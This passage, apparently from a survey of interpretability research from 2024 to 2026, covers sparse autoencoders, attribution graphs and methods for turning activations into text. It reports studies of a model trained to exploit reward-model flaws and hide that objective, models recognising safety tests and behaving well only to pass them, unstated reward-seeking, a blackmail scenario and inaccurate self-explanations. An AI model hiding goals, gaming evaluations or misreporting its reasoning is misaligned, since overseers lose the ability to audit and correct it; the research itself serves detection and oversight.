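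This would be a serious problem for anyone using features to monitor a model. A feature for deception might respond correctly in every example a researcher checks and still fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own narrow feature. Researchers need another way of detecting the concept to find such gaps.

**Unexplained residue.** Every dictionary leaves some of the activations unexplained, and making it larger might never fix this. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, and it fitted much better with a term that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary:

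remaining error ≈ exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × ln k)

Here *k* is the number of features that may be active on each token. For an unlimited dictionary, the formula gives an error of about 20% of the variation in the activations with 32 active features, and about 18% with 128. Both figures are extrapolations. Some of what is lost may be noise that the model doesn't use, which would make the loss harmless. But some may be information in a form that a short sum of directions can't capture, and the sharp drop in GPT-4's quality suggests that at least part of what the dictionary missed was important.

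An autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary, even with the same model and data. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who trained a second one-layer model from a different starting point and found an Arabic-script feature that closely matched the one in the first model.

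This fault weakens the idea that a dictionary lists the concepts a model really uses more than the others do. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well but share only half of their features, there is no obvious reason to treat either as the correct list. Barez and colleagues recommend describing a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. A single feature can still be useful if it passes causal tests such as those on Claude, but failing to find a feature for a concept is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

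Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew what a correct dictionary would look like, a difficulty that lay behind several of these problems. They could measure the reconstruction error and the number of active features, but these were only proxies for an accurate account of how the model works. In 2025, researchers began to test sparse autoencoders against simpler methods on practical tasks.

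### Tools for outsiders

Training a dictionary requires billions of activations, which only someone with the model's weights can collect. Outsiders could therefore do this work only on open-weight models. Large dictionaries were expensive to train, so several groups began to share theirs.

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. Another group published Llama Scope for an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers the newer Gemma 3 models. Barez and colleagues describe the two Gemma collections as the main open resources for models with more than 10 billion weights.

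Neuronpedia, an open website, makes many of these dictionaries easier to use. A visitor can look up a feature and read the texts that activate it without training anything. Someone who also downloads the model and its dictionary can repeat the kinds of experiments Anthropic ran on Claude, such as switching a feature off or clamping it to a high value. They can also check the faults, for example by training a second dictionary with a different random seed and counting how many features match.

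Because of this, most of the evidence on how well different autoencoders work comes from the Gemma and Llama families, and researchers don't know how far it applies to other models. A dictionary also works only for the model and layer it was trained on, so one trained on Gemma 2 can't be used to read GPT-4's activations.

Outsiders could study closed models only through what the companies chose to release. OpenAI published its code, dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing GPT-4's features, and Anthropic offered a similar browser for Claude's. Researchers who disagreed with OpenAI about what a GPT-4 feature meant couldn't test their interpretation by trying a new sentence or clamping the feature, because both require running GPT-4 with access to its activations.

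## Tracing computations, and the results that lowered expectations, 2025

Sparse autoencoders let researchers list the concepts active at one point inside Claude or GPT-4, but did not show the steps that led from those concepts to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing those steps. The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a much simpler technique on a practical task, and that it would work on them less. By the end of the year, researchers disagreed openly about whether a complete understanding of models was still worth aiming for.

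### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by building a more readable copy of the model. Because most neurons have several meanings, the researchers replace the feed-forward layers with a "cross-layer transcoder". A sparse autoencoder tries to reproduce the same activations it reads. A transcoder reads what goes into a feed-forward layer and predicts what comes out, so its features do the layer's work. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one:

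features at layer ℓ: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

predicted output of layer ℓ: ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a₁ + D_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E_ℓ is the encoder matrix, and the D matrices are decoders, one for each pair of layers. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

The result is a rough copy. For an 18-layer test model, the copy with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard, because the researchers used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Still, a copy that differs from the original on half of those prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

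To remove the disagreement on a single prompt, the researchers run the original model, record the transcoder's error at each layer and position, and add these errors back as fixed "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns (the proportions in which each position takes in information from earlier ones) at their values from the original run. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the original's output, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the corrections differ for every input.

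Holding these things constant also makes influence easy to calculate. Each feature's reading before the threshold is then a sum of contributions, each equal to an earlier feature's activation times a fixed connection strength. In an invented example, a feature for saying "Austin" gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature for capital cities and −0.2 from an error node. The total is 3, most of it from the Texas feature. An attribution graph maps all such contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the predicted token.

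Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the least influential ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then label features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In their first example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model used Texas as an intermediate step without writing the word, although a direct path from Dallas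 to Austin also contributed.

The researchers still had only a hypothesis about Claude, because two networks can produce the same output in different ways. They tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels and groups before seeing these results, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit.

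The researchers also measured how an intervention changed other features, but this check was less informative because the procedure guaranteed that some of those changes would match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method that children learn at school. The attribution graph contains a different one:

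| Part of the sum | Claude's description | In the attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1 | Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5" |
| Size of the answer | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | Features for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" activate "the sum is near 92" |
| Result | 95 | Both routes together favour 95 |

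The two routes run in parallel, and neither carries a 1. The rough route doesn't need to be exact, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. If it estimates 92, which is three too low, 95 is still the nearest number ending in 5. The schoolbook description is partly right, since Claude does seem to have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as many people have. But a person who followed that description would be doing a different calculation from Claude's.

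The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features active. So Claude hadn't simply used one method for the bare sum and another in conversation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add because adding helped it predict numbers. Its explanations therefore need not match the method it uses. The false explanation isn't evidence that Claude meant to deceive anyone, but it is a good reason not to rely on a model's account of its own arithmetic.

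The "6 + 9" feature was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was an academic citation, where the model had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the model was using the feature to add. They couldn't explain how a citation leads the model to add.

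### A rhyme chosen in advance

Chat models write one token at a time, so a model could plausibly write a line of verse without planning and look for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like", which leads towards a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit".

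To test where the planning happened, they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at one token after another. The rhyme changed only when they did this at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. A couplet about moonlight that had ended in "the peaceful night" now ended with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the "rabbit" lines ended in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

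This is good evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but not that it always does. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or Claude may have improvised. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a follow-up by Hanna and Ameisen that sets two testable conditions for planning. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must influence the word it writes.

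### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, since no score measures satisfaction. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. That success rate is much better than nothing for a model people were using every day, but far too low for a safety check, because the prompts that can't be analyzed this way may be the ones that matter.

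One reason the method fails is that it copies the attention patterns, so it can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. When Claude completed a French sentence about the opposite of "small", a crucial step apparently worked by changing which positions the attention heads attended to, which the attribution graph couldn't show. A graph also wouldn't explain how GPT-2 small's name circuit draws attention away from "John", which is the circuit's main mechanism.

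Anthropic released a library for making these graphs so outsiders could try the method on other models, as described in *Open source circuit tracing*. Neuronpedia displays graphs for some of these models.

### A model with a hidden objective

In all these cases, the researchers knew which answer they wanted to explain, but an auditor may not know what to look for. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditing in this situation in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

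Researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, RLHF's stand-ins for human raters, would score highly. First they trained it on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide its objective. The model also exploited other flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a set of specific habits.

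Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, used sparse autoencoders to find suspicious features, and tried unusual prompts. One technique from this work, explained in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model may then reveal something it has learned to hide when answering as the assistant.

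This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for giving auditors more than black-box access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the winning teams had several advantages at once. The training data contained documents that described the flaws outright, and a real developer's hidden problem may not be documented this way. Amodei fairly summarizes the result in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing only that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. A larger rerun in 2026, with 56 models, found little benefit from sparse autoencoders.

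### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A fairer way to judge a tool is to compare it with the best alternative on the same task. For detecting a known concept, the obvious alternative is a linear probe, which doesn't require a dictionary. A researcher collects examples labelled as with or without the concept, and a program finds the weighted sum of the model's activations that best separates the two groups.

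Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two kinds of detector for harmful requests, one built from a few sparse autoencoder features and one using every activation. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples, using the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. They tested them on 3,850 examples of different kinds, including harmful requests disguised with new tricks and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capitals. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well here, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

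The linear probe did better instead, scoring above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples well. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Further training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders had also lost some of the relevant information altogether, since a linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored up to 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations.

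The result can't show that the autoencoders are useless, because it covers one task on one model, and they could hardly have done better than a near-perfect probe. They also revealed a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have relied on question marks instead of recognising harmful intent. The team corrected this before training the probes. But if a dictionary listed the concepts a model uses, a few entries should have been enough to recognise harmful intent. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the dictionary had missed the concept or the model had no single concept for it.

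Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had made the front page. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation examples, then scored it on separate test examples. This avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score, which produces some winners by luck.

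With plenty of data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in ways that might favour autoencoders. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers rare, or mislabelled up to half of the training examples. On average, autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions. They also did worse than ordinary probes on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language.

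Autoencoder features exposed mislabelled examples in a grammar dataset, and combining features across a whole text sometimes beat a probe that read only the last token. But simple methods could do the same once Kantamneni and colleagues improved them. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to win, and they write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times. They don't rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks, but they show that a positive result means little without a serious attempt to match it with simpler methods.

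Wu and colleagues (2025) tested control as well as detection in *AxBench*. They tried to make Gemma 2 models include a chosen concept in their answers, and had another model rate the results from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while turning up an autoencoder feature scored less than 0.2. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which showed that a feature affects behaviour, not that changing features is the best way to control it. Prompting also won't always work, because a model that suspects it is being tested has little reason to believe a prompt that says it isn't.

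Heap and colleagues (2025) raised a different doubt by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing, but their features scored about as well on automated interpretability ratings as those of trained models. This is probably because text has its own structure, and some of it survives in a random network. For example, a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and can exist without any training.

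In a similar check in 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found mostly trivial or unclear features. Both findings can be true if trivial features that a person would dismiss get high automated ratings. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a concept. This objection applies less to the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, because a random network has no sensible behaviour for a feature to change.

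### An "MRI for AI", or a misguided quest

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, a month after both the attribution graphs and DeepMind's negative results. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably diagnose problems such as deception even in very advanced models. He said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years. Anthropic also set a nearer goal for interpretability, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

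Amodei argued that this was urgent because AI might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. If so, the full scan would arrive years after the systems it was most needed for. He recognised the problem, and proposed more research funding, disclosure rules and limits on chip exports to China partly to gain time. His case for more research is good even if his forecast for the scan is too optimistic. That forecast rested largely on the recent circuit results, from a method that had worked for about one prompt in four.

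Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole approach will probably fail. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. Like Gyges, they doubt that anyone could condense terabytes of weights into perhaps a kilobyte that a person can hold in mind. If that were possible, they say, engineers could have built a far smaller model. A summary would also tend to leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

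That is a serious objection to explaining an entire model, but a much weaker one to explaining single answers, which can involve only a few steps, such as those from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, including a 2023 DeepMind study in which months of work on one task in a 70-billion-weight model revealed only part of the mechanism. Their list of disappointments leaves out attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier, so their verdict that returns were "roughly nonexistent" seems too harsh.

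In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts draws the opposite lesson from the comparison with nature. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. Researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do, but they still have to explain learned weights that nobody designed.

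Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and strengthening or weakening them. This also involves looking inside the model, but it doesn't trace the individual steps of the computation, so it could detect that a model is being dishonest without explaining how the dishonesty arose.

### Can interpretability catch a deceptive model?

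In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025, Neel Nanda of DeepMind explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He had accepted the argument that a deceptive model can give whatever answers its examiners want, but that its internal processing should be much harder to fake. He now thinks that people who make this argument judge tests of a model's outputs by a strict standard and assume that interpretability would meet it, though even the best interpretability tools leave errors that may never go away. Evidence of deception could be in the part that the tools miss, so an auditor can't rule deception out.

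Nanda first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable path, then added a correction because Amodei's essay doesn't go that far. He thinks neither kind of method will give high reliability against an AI far more intelligent than people. He tentatively suggests that high reliability would mean stopping a catastrophe 99.9% of the time. He still wants both kinds of method, since they may fail in different cases. Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda from that July, gives a more modest target of catching 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, and covering the gaps with other techniques.

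### DeepMind turns pragmatic

By December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team regretted spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because nobody knew how to tell from a lower error what the autoencoders could do.

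Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had got better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers computed a vector, the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector from a single pair of prompts.

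This work was useful, and it required very little understanding of how the model recognises a test. The 8% is harder to interpret than the 0%, though, because altering a model's activations could itself cause misbehaviour. DeepMind mentions this difficulty in its general advice and also warns that researchers can fool themselves with a convenient task. A lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts about lying could score very well and still miss strategic deception.

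DeepMind didn't abandon sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post came out, Nanda (2025) calls them "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. They do worse than other methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This distinction fits most of the year's evidence. Researchers looking for the hidden objective didn't know what it was, while DeepMind, Kantamneni and colleagues, and *AxBench* all tested concepts chosen in advance.

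Some readers thought the new approach would discourage important science. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical use of their theories before developing them. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Each is probably right about a different kind of research, but neither commenter showed which kind interpretability needs now. DeepMind had also allowed research driven by curiosity, as long as researchers checked after a couple of weeks whether it had led to anything they could test.

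### Networks built to be legible

Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the fullest defence of the original goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares understanding a mechanism to switching from print statements and guesswork to a proper debugger. He also argues that knowing why a safety method works helps researchers predict when it will stop working. This matters if future models are very different from current ones, because a method that has only passed tests on current models may then fail without warning.

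His main evidence was a project that OpenAI had published in November 2025. The researchers trained new models instead of analyzing a finished one, and they kept nearly all the weights at zero so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do a given task. One task was to end a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and uses attention to copy that information to the end of the text.

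Gao compares such circuits with the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The name circuit includes 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, 1,664 in total, and leaves the feed-forward layers unexplained. The new circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand one in a day. They also pass a harder test, in which OpenAI replaced everything outside the circuit with averages from the full range of training text. Wang and colleagues had tested the name circuit with averages from very similar sentences, which still contain some information about the task.

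The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because OpenAI built networks that were easy to read, while Wang and colleagues studied one that already existed. Neurons picked at random from the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao also accepts that the approach can't scale to the most advanced models. He hopes that small, readable models will reveal patterns that recur in larger ones, and that researchers can extend the technique to small parts of existing models.

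A commenter on Gao's post doubted that "full understanding" was attainable, because answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network, and networks can compensate for damage, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He thinks better tests could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model.

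## Reading unspoken reasoning, and the dispute over how much is understood, 2026

Many chat models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch problems such as cheating. This works only if the text includes the important steps. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute titled its December 2026 account of tests on Mythos 5.2 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

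A model may do more of its reasoning internally without hiding anything, just as people stop writing out sums they can do in their heads. But if developers can no longer rely on the model's written reasoning, they need another way to study how it reasons. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods for turning activations into words. Natural language autoencoders write a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the Jacobian lens lists single words.

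### Turning an activation into text

With a sparse autoencoder, a person or another model has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, skip that step by using ordinary text in place of the features. They make two extra copies of the model they want to study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation, taken from a single layer and token position, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
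2. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the activation, and tries to rebuild the activation from it.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the difference between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Gradient descent can improve the reconstructor directly. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The researchers measure success on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect match. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

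This training doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the descriptions did turn into garbled text. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both copies on these summaries. They later paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The summaries may still have taught the verbalizer to write whatever sounds plausible for a language model to be thinking. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

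The researchers tested whether editing the descriptions could change what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, using the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit from Anthropic's 2025 work. The description of Claude's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at the line break. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

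That edit contained the word the researchers wanted, so it might simply have made "mouse" more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoided this problem. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. But small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the experiment didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public API.

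The most convincing result came from a real fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before Claude wrote any Russian, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which confirmed the cause without relying on the descriptions.

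### Signs that Claude recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it could also recognise one without writing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the descriptions contained signs of this:

| Situation | Conversations with signs of test awareness |
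|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai, from users who had agreed to their use in training | under 1% |

In the destructive-action test, Claude never wrote that it suspected anything.

To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each conversation and counted a conversation as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. An AI grader made these judgments and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, 26% of conversations would count as aware. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude was 26% confident it was being tested, or that it represented being tested a quarter of the time.

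Random errors by the verbalizer can't easily explain the difference between 26% and under 1%, but the content of the conversations might. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, and a model could recognise a well-known set of problems without concluding that it is being tested.

The researchers got better evidence by varying how much a situation resembled a test. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like requests from real users. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. In six evaluations, they also changed Claude's activations using a vector that represents being tested. Adding the vector increased the signs of awareness, and subtracting it reduced them. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a test.

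A low score is weaker evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. In a scenario where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed signs of awareness of a test less often than Claude's written reasoning did. The 50 sampled tokens came from replies several thousand tokens long, so they could easily miss the passage where Claude mentioned a test. But the descriptions of tokens right next to such passages often showed no awareness either.

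### Another attempt at the hidden objective

Anthropic also tried the method on the model from its 2025 auditing exercise, which it had secretly trained to exploit flaws in reward models. This time the auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to find the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and establish that the model knew they exploited documented flaws in reward models.

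Anthropic reports that auditors using a natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors using other tools, including sparse autoencoders, won less than 3% of the time. This is an advance on the 2025 exercise, in which all three winning teams could search the training data.

Even with the new tool, the auditors failed at least 85% of the time. Running them repeatedly would help only partly. If each run had an independent 12% chance of success, ten runs would include at least one success 72% of the time, but the developer would still have to work out which of the ten reports to believe.

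The researchers also relied on earlier work to choose which layer to study. That work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, so they trained the autoencoder there. The output of an autoencoder trained two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits, but not the reward models behind them. An auditor studying an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.

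They also revised the grading rules from an earlier study to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change is defensible because the old rules favoured evidence from training data, but it makes the success rate depend partly on their own judgment. The new method did not help auditors who could search only the pre-training data, because those auditors found the documents about the flaws almost immediately.

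### Invented details, at 500 tokens each

The verbalizer's descriptions often include invented details. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Readers can catch these mistakes by rereading the input, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way.

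Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more often right about the general theme of a text than about its details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore give more weight to themes and repeated claims when reading descriptions, and try to confirm important findings by other means. For example, Claude once reported 491, the correct answer to a sum, although a calculator rigged by the researchers had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph of the same answer supported this.

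But the researchers could establish those rules only for claims about the input text, which they could check, and the rules may not hold for claims about reasoning. More training didn't reduce the share of false claims. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so its description of an activation might also include inferences that the original model never made.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics chips, not counting the preparation with summaries. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer conversations in full. A developer can use the method to investigate a suspicious conversation,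 but finding that conversation among millions requires a method that uses less computation.

### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a much cheaper method. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens uses one such table for each layer ℓ:

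J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

- **h_(ℓ, t)** is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position *t*.
- **h_(final, t′)** is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one.
- The **average** covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts.
- **norm** is the model's usual rescaling step.
- **W_U** is the model's last matrix, which gives the token scores.

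The researchers calculate how a small change to the vector in the middle of the model would affect the vector at the end, and average the resulting table over many texts. They then multiply an activation by the averaged table and score the result as if it were a final vector. The effect of a change on a single prompt depends on what the model is doing there, so they use the average to find the activation's general tendency to bring up a word.

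Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. At the last layer, a high first number favours "ant" and a high second number favours "spider". A middle layer stores the same information in the opposite order, and later layers swap the numbers. If the middle activation is (3, 1), scoring it directly wrongly ranks "ant" above "spider". The Jacobian accounts for the swap by turning (3, 1) into (1, 3), which ranks "spider" first. The logit lens, an older method, scores activations directly, so it works much less well in early layers.

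Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" appeared near the top of the lens's list, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how far the activations extended in the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else alone. The answer changed from 8 to 6. The same procedure worked in other kinds of task:

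| Task | Unspoken word | Replacement | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence about the animal that spins webs | spider | ant | 8 → 6 |
| Finish a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night" | fight | light | "coming fight" → "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of "small", in Chinese | big, bigger | long, longer | Chinese for "big" → Chinese for "long" |

On 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, the researchers swapped that step for a random alternative of the same kind. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 then gave the matching new answer 70% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 54% of the time. To check whether the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the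 model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

Gurnee and colleagues call these representations a workspace because many different computations can use them. When they swapped the representation of "France" for that of "China", the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent with China's. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Different computations do share these representations, but the lens doesn't capture them equally well for every concept.

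### What the lens leaves out

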